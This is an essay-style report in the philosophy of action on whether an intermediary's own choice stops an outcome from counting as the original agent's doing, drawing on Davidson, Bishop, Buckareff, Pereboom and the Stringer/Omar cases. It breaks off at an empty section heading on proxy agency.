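# Whether an intermediary's own agency breaks attribution of the outcome to the original agent

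## What makes an outcome someone's own doing?

People often bring about outcomes through other people. A client instructs a broker, or an informer passes on an address, and someone else then decides what to do. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether, after that second decision, the outcome is still something the first person did, caused or must answer for. The dispute arises in the philosophy of action, the theory of causation, moral philosophy and criminal law. It now also concerns artificial intelligence, where one system may hand parts of a task to others that make their own plans. In this report, the original agent is the one whose intention or instruction starts the chain of events, and the intermediary is the person or system through whose behaviour that chain leads to the outcome. Attribution means assigning the outcome to someone.

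*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) presents two cases that isolate the problem. In both, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In Lone Killer, he tracks Mouzone down and shoots him, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him, and Mouzone dies at once. In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar, a notorious stickup man, thinks the death was an accidental fall. Stringer tells him the truth, expecting with the same probability that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it, finds Mouzone and shoots him dead.

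Stringer's part is nearly the same in both cases. He has the same intention and the same odds, and in each case he makes a small bodily movement, with his index finger in Lone Killer and with his vocal cords, tongue and lips in Testimony, and the death comes about as he planned. The cases differ in what comes between the movement and the death, which is a handgun in Lone Killer and Omar in Testimony. Unlike the gun, Omar could have walked away, and he is himself open to blame for the killing. Stringer also tells no lie and makes no threat, which matters because deceit or coercion would give a separate reason to doubt that Omar's choice was fully his own.

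### Four meanings of "his doing"

Someone who calls Mouzone's death Stringer's doing may mean that killing Mouzone is one of the things Stringer has done. In Lone Killer, it plainly is. In Testimony, the answer may depend on what "kill" means. Blomberg concedes that if the word's meaning rules out an intermediary's intentional action, then Stringer did not kill Mouzone.

The speaker may mean only that Stringer caused the death. A cause need not be an agent; a low-pressure system causes bad weather. A person's bodily movements can also cause things that he does not do. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes a naval officer who loses his balance when a wave hits and falls against a button, which fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The fall caused the sinking, but nobody would count the officer as its agent.

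Moral responsibility is a different matter. Blomberg defines a person as morally responsible for an action or outcome when she is related to it in such a way that blame would be appropriate if it were bad, and praise if it were good. This definition makes people morally responsible even for drinking a glass of water, though that would not normally be worth mentioning. Blame here means moral anger from others and guilt in the person herself.

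Legal liability depends on rules that a legal system could have set differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* points out that under recklessness, negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of fault), someone can be liable for an effect without having intentionally done or omitted anything. Someone can also be morally to blame without being legally liable. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable in the Testimony case, yet he argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing, a conclusion that many philosophers reject.

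An intermediary may therefore break one of these links and leave another intact. Because of Omar's choice, the killing might not count as something Stringer did, even though Stringer remains a cause of the death. That choice might also clear Stringer in court without easing his conscience. "I didn't do it" is often a good excuse, but only when the blame rests on having done the thing. The parties disagree, in part, about whether blame rests on that when people act through others.

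### Reasons as causes

Even in Lone Killer, we need to explain what makes the movement of Stringer's finger an action rather than a spasm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats the causal theory of action as the standard theory. It holds that behaviour is an intentional action when the agent's intention, or his beliefs and desires, cause it in the right way.

Davidson gave the theory its modern form in a 1963 essay. When someone acts for a reason, he has what Davidson called a pro attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing whim) and believes that his action is of that kind. I flip the switch because I want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called this pair the primary reason and claimed that it causes the action.

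Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help, and exercise, yet be exercising for a different reason. The desire and the belief would then justify what he does without explaining it. For him to exercise because he wants to lose weight, something must connect that reason to the action, and Davidson could find no good candidate except causation. A minority of philosophers defend non-causal accounts, in which a reason makes an action intelligible without producing it.

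Buckareff (2025) states the general commitment in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*: an agent's bodily or mental activity is an intentional action if and only if an appropriate mental item that rationalizes the activity also causes it in the right way and causally explains it. In many recent versions, that item is an intention, which defenders of these versions no longer think can be reduced to a belief and a desire.

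People also do things they never meant to do. Davidson accounts for these by holding that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description. In his example, if I deliberately tip out my cup, knowing it holds coffee, I spill the coffee intentionally. If I tip it out thinking it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, because I emptied the cup intentionally and emptying the cup was spilling the coffee. If you jog my hand and the coffee spills, I have not acted at all. Hamlet's killing of Polonius is like the second case. He intentionally kills the man behind the arras, who is Polonius, so killing Polonius is his action even though he does not do it intentionally.

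### Basic actions and the accordion effect

People do most things by doing something else. Stringer kills Mouzone by shooting him, shoots him by pulling the trigger, and pulls the trigger by bending a finger. Bending the finger is a basic action, meaning one that an agent performs directly. The other three are non-basic actions, which he performs by doing something else. Ordinary speech reflects this difference, since people say that someone caused a fire but rarely that he caused himself to raise his arm. *Causing Things and Doing Things* finds in the work of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré the assumption that we understand some simple doings without the notion of cause.

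Describing an action involves causation once the description extends beyond the person's bodily movement. Suppose a man moves his finger and flicks a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a prowler outside that someone is at home. The man flicked the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler, even though he didn't know the prowler was there. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze the description down to the finger movement or stretch it to include more of the consequences. In Feinberg's own example, quoted in Fockner's *What is the accordion effect?* (2013), Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, and we can say "simply that Peter killed him".

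Feinberg and Davidson meant slightly different things by the accordion effect. Davidson held that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Feinberg's version concerns what an agent does, and it requires a specific verb that includes the result, as "kill" includes "cause to die". It therefore doesn't cover a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident, because English has no verb for causing an accident. Fockner's explanation is that Feinberg started with sentences about what people did and looked for the causal claim in them, while Davidson started with a movement and traced its results. Both versions are easy to accept when only switches, doors or startled hearts come between the movement and the result. It is much less clear whether they still hold when the result depends on another person's decision, since causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving it.

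Davidson took the accordion effect, in which we describe an agent as doing what their action caused, as a mark of agency, because we don't treat the consequences of other events this way. If an officer presses a button to call for tea but fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he has sunk the ship, because pressing the button was intentional under some description. We would not say he sank it if he had merely fallen against the button. Davidson admitted that this test works for only some cases and doesn't explain what makes the basic action an action.

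Davidson holds that the man at the switch performed one action, which can be described in several ways. Alvin Goldman, another causal theorist, counted a separate action for each act-property that the man's behaviour exemplifies, so flicking the switch and alerting the prowler are two actions. Other philosophers treat some actions as parts of larger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that little else depends on which way of counting one chooses. That seems right for the present question too, but Davidson's way makes the question easier to state.

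Davidson gives the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and the poison does the rest. Her killing the king is the same action as her moving her hand, described in terms of its result. Davidson concluded that we only ever move our bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". (He later added that this remark is misleading out of context, because moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body.) If we apply this to Testimony, Stringer has finished acting by the time he stops talking, and whether he killed Mouzone depends on whether "killing Mouzone" is a true description of that talking. But in this case the rest was up to Omar rather than nature.

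### Deviant chains, and chains through a second agent

The causal theory contains the phrase "in the right way", which has proved hard to define. Davidson showed why the theory needs it with a case from 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. He had reasons to let go, and they caused the other man's fall, but he did not choose to let go or do so intentionally.

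The climber's case involves a deviant causal chain, in which an intention, or a belief and desire, causes what it was directed at, but in a way that stops the result from counting as intentional action. The fault lies before the climber's bodily movement or in its production, so he performs no basic action. Philosophers call this basic deviance.

Deviance can also set in after the body has moved, which is called non-basic, or consequential, deviance. Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett the example of a gunman who shoots at his victim and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a nephew who sets out to murder his uncle for the inheritance and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The gunman fires on purpose and the nephew drives on purpose, but neither kills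 intentionally, because the death comes about in a way that has almost nothing to do with the plan.

As one repair, David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about through roughly the steps the agent had in mind: trigger, shot, bullet, wound. The case of the pigs fails that test. Davidson was unsure whether the test would deal with every such case, and he thought it did not help with the climber, where the problem is how the reasons set the body moving. He said he despaired of spelling out how reasons must cause a movement. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this pessimism. Most defenders of the causal theory have been more hopeful, and they hold that intentions guide and sustain a movement as well as starting it. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* examines a related proposal, that the movement must be sensitive to exactly what the agent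 intended.

Testimony passes Armstrong's test because Stringer expected Omar to learn the truth, want revenge, decide on it and shoot, and each of these things happened in that order. If Omar's choice does keep the death from being Stringer's doing, the reason would have to be that one of the steps was someone else's action, since the death was not a fluke.

In 1989, the philosopher of action John Bishop called chains of that sort "heteromesial". Buckareff quotes him as saying that they run "from intention to matching behavior through the intentional actions of a second agent". The term leaves open whether a chain is deviant, and Bishop thought that some heteromesial chains are harmless. The examples he focused on are stranger than Testimony. In them, the second agent comes between a person's intention and the movement of that person's own body, for instance by working the nerves to his arm.

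*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* distinguishes those examples from ordinary dealings between people, in which a causal chain starts with one person's basic action and ends with another's. Stringer's case is ordinary in this sense. He moves his own lips and tongue, so he has clearly acted, and the open question is how much of what followed was his doing. When a second agent operates the first agent's nerves, it is doubtful whether the first has acted at all.

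## Is an action still mine if another agent has to carry out my intention?

In 1979 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a patient's intentions from his brain state. The patient intends to move his arm. The neurophysiologist, as the intermediary, sees this, decides on this occasion to give the patient what he wants, and stimulates the nerves to the muscles so that the arm moves exactly as the patient intended. Peacocke judged that the movement is not one of the patient's intentional actions.

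Ten years later John Bishop described a case in which the helper does less. A patient's motor nerves no longer reach the muscles, and an assistant holds together the wires that bridge the gap. The patient decides to move his arm, the signal crosses the wires, and the arm moves. The assistant acts intentionally throughout, and the arm would drop if he let go, yet it is hard to deny that the patient moves his own arm.

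The two cases look alike. In both, the patient's intention causes a movement that fits it, through someone else's intentional action. Both also pass the sensitivity test for deviant causal chains, because a slightly different intention would have produced a slightly different movement. The neurophysiologist's case passes easily because he copies the intention in detail. Davidson's nervous climber fails the test, since his hands would have slackened in the same way however he had intended to let go.

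### Excluding every second agent

Peacocke dealt with his own case by adding a clause to the theory, requiring that the chain from intention to movement not run through another person's intentions. The clause rests on the assumption that an agent must originate his own actions. Myles Brand, another causal theorist, held a similar view in 1984. He wrote that other people can guide, command or even hypnotize someone into acting, but "no one can perform someone else's action".

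Brand's principle does not settle the matter, though it sounds undeniable. The assistant holds the wires while the patient moves his arm, and neither performs the other's action. To reach Peacocke's verdict on the neurophysiologist, we would have to add that a movement resulting from the neurophysiologist's action cannot also be the patient's action, which is the point in dispute.

The clause also awkwardly implies that Bishop's patient never moves his arm, even though he decides when and how it moves and can change course halfway. Jesús Aguilar, in his conference paper *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, calls the exclusion arbitrary. He argues that we can easily conceive of such cases, and that the causal theory elsewhere accepts chains that pass through people's actions as readily as chains that pass through wires and nerves. A causal theorist who rejects this one link must therefore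 explain what is wrong with it. Aguilar mentions the alternative of accepting that the neurophysiologist's patient does move his arm, but he thinks strong intuitions count against it.

David Pears had offered a reason for the exclusion a few years before Peacocke wrote. In *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, Pears describes a gunman who is about to squeeze the trigger and does not know that an accident has severed the nerve to his finger. Just then, lightning sends a current down the severed nerve, and the finger moves as he intended. He has not moved it, because the match is pure coincidence. Pears then replaces the lightning with a physiologist who always observes the impulse above the cut and always reproduces it below. The sequence is now reliable, but Pears still denies that moving the finger is the gunman's basic action.

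Pears would allow that the man moves his finger if a prosthetic device bridged the gap in the nerve, so he did not object to the unnatural route as such. He called such a device an action-aid, by analogy with a hearing aid. He argued that the physiologist and his equipment are not an action-aid, because the equipment is not regularly attached to the man's body and works only through the physiologist's agency.

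The point about attachment is weak. If the equipment were permanently strapped to the patient, with the physiologist at the controls in another room, the case would seem no different. The point about agency is stronger, but the wires also work only while the assistant does his job. Pears concluded that an action-aid must be in some sense part of the agent and "operated by himself alone". Read strictly, this condition rules out the assistant as well as the physiologist. Read more loosely, it allows the assistant, because he only keeps the wires in place while the patient operates them. Bishop's theory can be seen as an attempt to explain that difference.

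### Control and feedback

Bishop thought that an intermediary prevents an outcome from being the original agent's action only by taking direct control away from that agent. He counted the neurophysiologist as a preemptive intermediary of this sort, and the assistant as merely part of the mechanism through which the patient controls his arm.

To explain what control is, Bishop looked at movements in progress. Someone reaching for a cup keeps adjusting the reach because signals about the arm's position and the state of the muscles travel back to the brain. When the assistant holds the wires, those signals can still get back to the patient, but when the neurophysiologist moves the arm, any signals go to the neurophysiologist. In that second case, some mechanism still keeps the arm in line with the patient's intention, but the patient isn't the one regulating the movement.

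Bishop built this into a definition. A person performs a basic intentional action if and only if:

- she has a basic intention to do the thing in question; and
- this intention causes the fitting behaviour through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition, and if that mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to her central mental processes "if to anyone's".

He called the result the "Final Breakthrough", since he believed that these conditions were at last both necessary and sufficient.

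Aguilar's counterexample in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* adds only one connection, in which the neurophysiologist passes the feedback on to the patient's brain. Both then receive it, so the patient meets Bishop's conditions, but the neurophysiologist still chooses to produce the movement. Bishop can hardly object to the relay, because he lets the assistant carry signals from the brain to the arm, and there is no obvious reason to let a person carry signals in that direction but not the other.

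Bishop could insist that the feedback must go only to the patient. Aguilar replies that this assumes the point in dispute. The requirement also seems too strict. If the assistant clipped a meter to the patient's sensory nerves and watched the needle, the assistant would receive feedback too, and the patient would go on moving his arm as before.

Another counterexample needs no second agent. Aguilar imagines a patient who steers his movement by mirrors and fake images. What he sees does not come from his own arm, but the arm happens to go where he intended. His intention causes the movement, the sensitivity condition holds and he receives feedback, yet the movement matches his intention only by accident. An experiment that T. I. Nielsen published in 1963 shows that people can be fooled in this way. Subjects saw another person's hand moving exactly as their own did, and they firmly believed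 it was the hand they were moving. Bishop could require that the feedback come from the movement itself, but he would then need a theory of when a signal carries information about its source, and that problem has its own deviant cases.

Aguilar adds that Bishop's account of the intention itself is unclear. If one intention both starts a movement and responds to feedback as the movement unfolds, Bishop has to explain how it persists and does both. If several intentions are involved, he has to explain how they work together.

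The relay is most damaging to Bishop's test for second agents, though its force depends on an intuition. With feedback, the patient can see the cup slide, change his intention and get a different movement. Someone attracted to Bishop's account of control might then say that this patient does move his arm, using an unusually elaborate prosthesis. Bishop himself could not easily say this, because he held that how the patient's body moves remains up to the neurophysiologist, even one with a general policy of matching the patient's intentions.

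### Whose mechanism is it?

Aguilar sought his own solution in reliability in *Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability* (2012). As *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Yashin, 2025) summarizes it, the approach identifies an agent's repertoire of actions by analysing the mechanisms that enable him to perform each type of action. This would explain what goes wrong in the climber's case. He is able to let go of a rope, but an attack of nerves is not the mechanism that gives him this ability.

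Yashin thinks the solution is not fully developed, because it does not explain how to identify the mechanisms that support a given type of action. Cases involving a second agent show this gap. In Pears's example, the patient acts if the physiologist is one of the mechanisms that enable the patient to move a finger, but not if the physiologist is an outsider. The physiologist is fully reliable, but we cannot determine from his reliability whether he is one of those mechanisms.

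Yashin finds the same difficulty with brain–computer interfaces, which are real action-aids that translate a user's brain activity into commands for a machine. A patient with tetraplegia, who had 96 microelectrodes in her motor cortex, reported that she could control a robotic arm "automatically", without giving it separate mental commands. Yashin compares two equally efficient interfaces whose occasional malfunctions have different sources. He argues that whether a causal chain is deviant depends on where we draw the boundary of the system that enables the person to act. Where to draw it becomes an essential question only when a machine replaces the person's arm.

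In *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, Stout (2007) answers the boundary question without appealing to causal chains. He treats an action as a process in which a mechanism belonging to the agent produces whatever the agent's goal requires. His model is the wind drying the washing. If the wind instead blows open a window, which hits a button that starts the tumble dryer with the washing in it, the wind has caused the washing to be dry but has not dried it, because the drying mechanism is not the wind's.

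Stout applies this to a case from Robert Audi. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann likes to think she is making people do things that they would do anyway. She presses her buttons, and Tom looks at his watch when and how he intended to, without noticing anything odd. Stout thinks the case certainly involves agency, and the only doubt is whose. He attributes it to Ann because the mechanism is hers, even though Tom's body is part of it. He admits that he has not explained what makes a mechanism someone's own, but calls this a challenge for his theory rather than an objection to it. A critic may count it as an objection, since ownership is what distinguishes the neurophysiologist from the wires.

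### Guidance from outside

Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, says that one of the decisive challenges for a causal theory is to correctly identify what actually guides an action. Buckareff tries to meet this challenge by asking what kind of process is under way, which he thinks depends on the objects and causal powers at work in it. If someone swallows poison and then receives an antidote, the antidote adds a new power, and the poisoning becomes the neutralizing of a poison. Another person's guidance can similarly turn an exercise of the original agent's agency into something else.

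Buckareff sets two conditions on an exercise of intentional agency. The process must begin when the agent acquires an intention of his own in response to reasons. The agent must then guide the process until he has carried the intention out, using his own capacity to respond to his reasons and his surroundings. Peacocke's patient meets the first condition but not the second, because the neurophysiologist takes over once the patient has formed his intention.

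Buckareff states part of this too broadly. He writes that adding any relevant causal powers creates a different process, and that powers alien to the agent prevent the process from being an exercise of the agent's agency. Taken literally, this makes the assistant's grip on the wires an alien power too. But Buckareff adds that his point holds particularly when the agent is not knowingly cooperating with the other person, and he allows for outsiders who only help. His test seems to be who controls the process and whose goals it serves.

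This test can also apply when the intermediary is a device. Buckareff imagines a surgeon implanting a device programmed to carry out the patient's intentions when they align with the surgeon's own. The device has no intentions, but it implements its designer's, and Buckareff concludes that it undermines the patient's agency just as the surgeon would in person. He contrasts it with a prosthesis that replaces damaged pathways in the patient's prefrontal cortex and lets him make decisions again. The prosthesis does the job of a missing organic part, and the patient acts through it as he would have through that part.

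Buckareff compares two devices, both designed to work in a certain way. One carries out whatever the patient decides, while the other, the surgeon's implant, lets through only the decisions that suit someone else. The comparison is useful because neither device deliberates. If he is right about the surgeon's implant, an intermediary can stop an action from being someone's own without deciding anything at the time.

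Buckareff developed this account to answer Derk Pereboom, who argues that nobody is free or morally responsible if factors beyond their control determine what they decide. Pereboom's argument moves by small steps from a manipulated man to an ordinary one. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum starts deliberating. This strengthens his self-interested reasoning and so ensures that he will decide to murder Ms. White. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and that no difference between the cases could make him responsible in Case 4.

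Buckareff replies that in Case 1 Plum does not decide at all. Plum intends only to make up his mind, and the causal chain from that intention to its fulfilment runs through the neuroscientists, who steer it towards a decision to murder. Their intention is more specific than his, but Buckareff thinks the chain is deviant anyway. The chain would also be deviant if Maria intended to give to Oxfam and a neuroscientist who wanted her to give to some famine charity or other intervened to ensure that she did. In Case 4 nobody has taken over the guidance, so Plum is still responsible there, whatever we say about Case 1.

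The reply is hard to sustain for Case 1, because the neuroscientists do not produce Plum's decision in the way that Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces the arm movement. They make one set of reasons weigh more and leave Plum to reason. Pereboom compares this with learning that the home team has lost, which can also make someone more selfish without stopping him from deciding. Buckareff answers that the football result has no intention behind it and does not guide what follows. But an intention behind the influence cannot be enough to stop someone from deciding, because Stringer deliberately tells Omar something that will inflame him, and Omar still decides. Buckareff therefore has to rely on the directness of the intervention in Plum's brain. Pears had the opposite intuition about a similar case. He thought that a person is still the originator of an intentional action when an experimenter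 stimulates the event in the person's cortex that initiates the movement, though he conceded that such a case puts great strain on the concept.

Pereboom also holds that Plum would not be responsible if the manipulator were a machine that arose spontaneously, with no designer. Buckareff's point about implementing a designer's intentions by proxy does not apply to such a machine. Buckareff also grants that Pereboom could perhaps start the argument from Case 2, in which neuroscientists program Plum when they create him and never intervene directly. The account of outside guidance does not depend on the outcome of that debate, and it fits movements that a second agent produces better than decisions that the second agent only influences.

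### What "its own choices" could mean

People who think an intermediary breaks attribution often say that it acts on its own choices. They may mean that it could have refused, that it made a fresh decision on this occasion, or that it acted for a purpose of its own. An intermediary can have some of these features without the others, as we can see by comparing three variants of the neurophysiologist case with the wire-holder and the surgeon's implant.

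| Intermediary | Able to refuse? | Fresh decision each time? | What settles which of the patient's intentions go through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-holder | Yes | No | The patient |
| Neurophysiologist who always complies by policy | Yes | No | The patient, while the policy lasts |
| Neurophysiologist who vetoes one request in ten | Yes | Yes | The patient, minus what the helper rejects |
| Neurophysiologist who complies only because it suits him | Yes | Yes | The helper's purposes |
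| Surgeon's implant | No | No | The surgeon's purposes |

An intermediary's power to refuse is not enough to break attribution. The wire-holder can open his hand whenever he likes, but until he does, the patient moves his own arm. Stout discusses a variation on Ann's case that supports the same conclusion. Ann has resolved that Tom will look at his watch, and she will press the levers in his brain if he is not about to decide to do so himself. He decides on his own, and she does nothing. Stout follows Harry Frankfurt in holding Tom responsible, because what matters is the process that actually took place, and Ann's power played no part in it. The surgeon's implant suggests that the power to refuse is not necessary for breaking attribution either.

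Bishop and Buckareff seem to disagree about the helper who always complies. Bishop wrote that the movements of the patient's body are "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of matching the patient's intentions. Buckareff imagines neuroscientists who have pledged always to do what will enable Plum to achieve his goals, whatever they want, and he likens them to a reliable prosthesis.

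The neurophysiologist might drop his policy, but this cannot support Bishop's claim that the patient does not move his arm, since the assistant might equally drop the wires. Bishop's better argument is that the neurophysiologist initiates the nerve impulse and the patient has no further control once he has formed his intention. Whether this is true depends on how the neurophysiologist complies. If he reads the intention once and then produces the whole movement, the patient cannot redirect his hand when the cup is moved. Bishop is then right, and a pledge to keep complying would not change that. But if the neurophysiologist follows the patient's intention from moment to moment and relays the feedback, the patient can steer his arm about as well as he could through the wires. Each impulse still begins with an act of the neurophysiologist's, but this seems a weak reason to deny that the patient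 moves his arm when the neurophysiologist has nothing left to decide.

A pledge is also firmer than a policy. Someone who matches another person's intentions for amusement may stop when he gets bored, whereas Buckareff's neuroscientists have set their own wishes aside. Buckareff cites Bishop's book here, so the two may disagree less than the quotation suggests. His comparison with a prosthesis is limited, because he says that Plum and the pledged neuroscientists would share responsibility for the decision to kill White, and a prosthesis can't be responsible for anything. Even if a helper is like a prosthesis in that the original agent is the one who acts, the helper can still share the blame.

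The helper who vetoes one request in ten is troubling because he inspects every request, so the nine movements that take place also have his approval. His lower reliability is not the problem. Pears points out that a man whose motor nerves were almost gone would seldom manage to clench his fist, but would be clenching it intentionally when he did, and nine successes in ten is far better than that.

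To test whether approval matters by itself, suppose the wire-holder has the same habit. He learns what the patient is about to do and lets go of the wire one time in ten. The other nine times, the patient's own signal drives the arm and the patient corrects it as it moves, while the wire-holder's approval consists only in not interfering. It would be strange to say that the patient had not moved his arm on those occasions. The neurophysiologist's decision to let a request through also produces the movement, so there is a stronger case that the patient did not move his arm. Even so, a helper who can only comply or block can never make the arm do something the patient did not intend, whereas in Buckareff's worst cases a second agent can guarantee the outcome that agent wants.

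The neurophysiologist's reasons for his vetoes also matter. Suppose the patient is trying to give up smoking and has asked him to block any reach for a cigarette. The vetoes then serve the patient's plan, and the neurophysiologist is much like the pledged helper. If he instead blocks whatever he disapproves of, his standards help to determine what the arm does over a day, so he and the patient both guide it.

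When a helper complies because it suits him, we have to separate his reason for taking the job from how he does it. The assistant may hold the wires only for the wages, and a neurophysiologist may match every intention because the pay is good, but neither motive affects whose arm movement it is. It does matter if the helper consults his own interests at each request and goes ahead only if the patient's intention serves them. The arm then follows the helper's aims, and would have stayed still if the patient had intended something that didn't serve them. Peacocke and Brand would exclude this chain, as they exclude all the others. Bishop and Buckareff would have reason to exclude it too, because the helper has taken over control.

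On any single successful occasion, these three helpers may do the same thing to the patient's nerves. They differ in what they would have done had the patient intended something else, a difference that also matters to philosophers who study robust causation. Of the three readings of "its own choices", guidance by a separate purpose fits the cases best. A fresh decision matters mainly because it can introduce such a purpose, though a purpose can also be built in beforehand, as the surgeon's implant shows. The tireless complier is the hard case because he has no competing purpose. Anyone who still feels that his involvement means the action is no longer the patient's must agree with Peacocke that it matters in itself whose act sends the impulse.

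Bishop allowed that a patient who has lost the basic action might still have indirect control over his body. Pears describes a child born with all his motor nerves severed. A therapist connects the loose ends to dials and teaches him to send particular impulses when she calls for them, until producing an impulse becomes something he can simply do. A patient who knew that a neurophysiologist was watching his nerves could learn to do the same, and send an impulse in order to get his arm moved. He would then have performed a basic action inside his own body, and the impulse would work as a request, much like asking another person to lift his arm for him.

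## If I get another person to do something, have I done it?

A patient who asks a nurse to lift his arm gets his arm lifted, but the nurse lifts it. Everyday English often marks this difference. Suppose a woman tells a jealous husband where his rival is drinking, and the husband goes there and kills him. She got the rival killed. If she paid the husband to do it, she had the rival killed. Few people would say in either case that she killed him. But if she had loosened a balcony railing and the rival had leaned on it and fallen, it would be natural to say "she killed him", even if she was miles away at the time.

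The accordion effect, which lets us describe someone's movement in terms of its consequences, seems to stop when another person decides to act. It does not stop merely because the consequences occur in another person. In Feinberg's example, Peter killed Paul by startling him, although the fright and the heart attack both took place in Paul.

Davidson addresses the problem in a footnote to "Agency", his 1971 essay on what makes an event someone's action. He supposes that Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and that Smith does so intentionally. We certainly won't conclude that Jones shot Clifford, he writes, and we may or may not say that Jones killed him. Davidson therefore prefers a more cautious statement of the accordion effect, that an agent causes what his actions cause. Someone who denies that Jones caused the death could still keep this formula, he adds, by denying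 that causation is transitive here, meaning that a cause of Smith's act need not be a cause of what that act causes.

The footnote matters because the essay elsewhere treats killing a person and causing his death as the same thing. Davidson needed this for the queen who pours poison into the king's ear, and he noted that his argument would still hold if he limited the claim to cases where causing the death is killing. The limited claim still covers the queen, because nobody else acts between her pouring the poison and the king's death.

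### Whose action is it?

Stringer told Omar the truth so that Omar would kill Mouzone. Whether Omar's shooting of Mouzone was also an action of Stringer's is a separate question from whether Stringer's talking to Omar was a killing.

The causal theory of action, which explains intentional action by its causes, seems to go wrong about the shooting. Stringer's intention caused him to speak, his words caused Omar to form an intention, and that intention caused Omar's finger to bend. If causation is transitive, Stringer's intention caused Omar's finger to bend, which was just what Stringer wanted. The theory may then imply that Omar's movement was something Stringer did. Its defenders could rule this out by stipulation, as Peacocke did for the neurophysiologist, or deny that one person's action can cause another's.

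In *Interpersonal Interactions and the Bounds of Agency* (2007), Aguilar accepts that people's actions can cause other people's actions, and he answers the objection with Davidson's view that we only ever perform basic actions. If we stretch the accordion as far as Omar's shot, we get a longer description of Stringer's talking, such as "telling Omar something that led him to shoot Mouzone", but not another action by Stringer. The shot is Omar's action because it is a movement of his body that he made intentionally, and it is also an outcome of Stringer's action.

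Blomberg points out that rival accounts of action also separate what Stringer did from what Omar did. Goldman, who counted actions more finely than Davidson, held that a person's basic action "generates" his non-basic actions but does not cause them. Stringer's talking caused Omar's shot, so it did not generate the shot, and the shot is not another of Stringer's actions. Other philosophers treat a killing as a large action that includes the finger movement as a part. A part does not cause the whole it belongs to, so Stringer's talking, which caused Omar's act, is not part of that act.

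These accounts all rely on our being able to tell whose basic action a movement is. That was hard in the neurophysiologist's case, but is easy here because Omar has normal control over his finger.

Many people still feel that nobody can cause another person's free action. Aguilar traces this intuition to our need to recognize that each agent has a sphere of influence and to keep those spheres intact. If he is right, a causal theorist can respect that need by attributing each action to the agent who performed it, while still saying that other people were among its causes.

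Davidson's observation about language supports this diagnosis. "The heat caused Samantha to return to Patna" suggests that the heat limited her freedom, while "The heat caused Samantha's return to Patna" does not. "Stringer caused Omar to shoot" also suggests compulsion, and someone who rejects that sentence may be rejecting only that suggestion. This doesn't prove the intuition wrong. Someone who thinks that free choices interrupt causal chains could agree with Aguilar about the spheres and add that this interruption is the difference between the two cases.

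### What "kill" allows

Omar did the shooting, but Stringer might also have killed Mouzone, by talking. Two people can kill the same man through separate acts, as when two poisoners each put half of a lethal dose in his soup.

People who deny that Stringer killed Mouzone usually appeal to the meaning of "kill". Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, observes that many ordinary action verbs require direct causation, which he defines as doing something without another's agency intervening. If you have someone else butter your bread, you haven't buttered it, because you are a cause of its being buttered but not in the way the verb requires. Blomberg lists Ludwig, Davidson and the legal philosopher John Gardner as holding this view of "kill". Davidson's inclusion is doubtful, because he clearly ruled out "shoot" for Jones but left "kill" open.

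"Shoot", "stab" and "butter" describe how someone did a thing, whereas "kill" describes only the result. We might therefore expect "kill" to apply more easily when someone acts through an intermediary, and sometimes it does. In 1940 Ramón Mercader, a Soviet agent, drove an ice axe into Leon Trotsky's head in Mexico on the orders of Stalin, who was on the other side of the world. Plenty of people would say that Stalin killed Trotsky, though nobody would say that he struck him.

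Blomberg, who raises this example, suggests an explanation based on the psychologist Phillip Wolff's work on direct causation. If we can properly say that the intermediary enabled the original agent to cause the death, then arguably the original agent killed the victim. Mercader enabled Stalin to reach a man he could not reach himself. In Stringer's case, it seems that Stringer instead helped Omar, who killed for his own revenge, by supplying the fact he was missing. This would explain why "Stringer killed Mouzone" sounds worse than "Stalin killed Trotsky", even though both men intended the death and both relied on someone who made his own decision.

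Defenders of the stricter view can reply that "Stalin killed Trotsky" is loose talk for "Stalin had Trotsky killed". Stalin did not kill Trotsky himself, and saying so seems to correct the original sentence. But it may only refine it, since "himself" adds a condition that the original sentence lacks. I doubt that ordinary usage is firm enough to decide between these readings.

One weakness of the enabling explanation is that we could just as well describe Stalin as enabling Mercader, whose mission depended on Soviet money and support. That description seems wrong because we already regard the murder as Stalin's project. Whether "kill" fits thus appears to depend on whose project we already take the killing to be. If so, we cannot infer from the verb that an intermediary's choice by itself prevents the original agent from having killed.

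### Acting through a proxy

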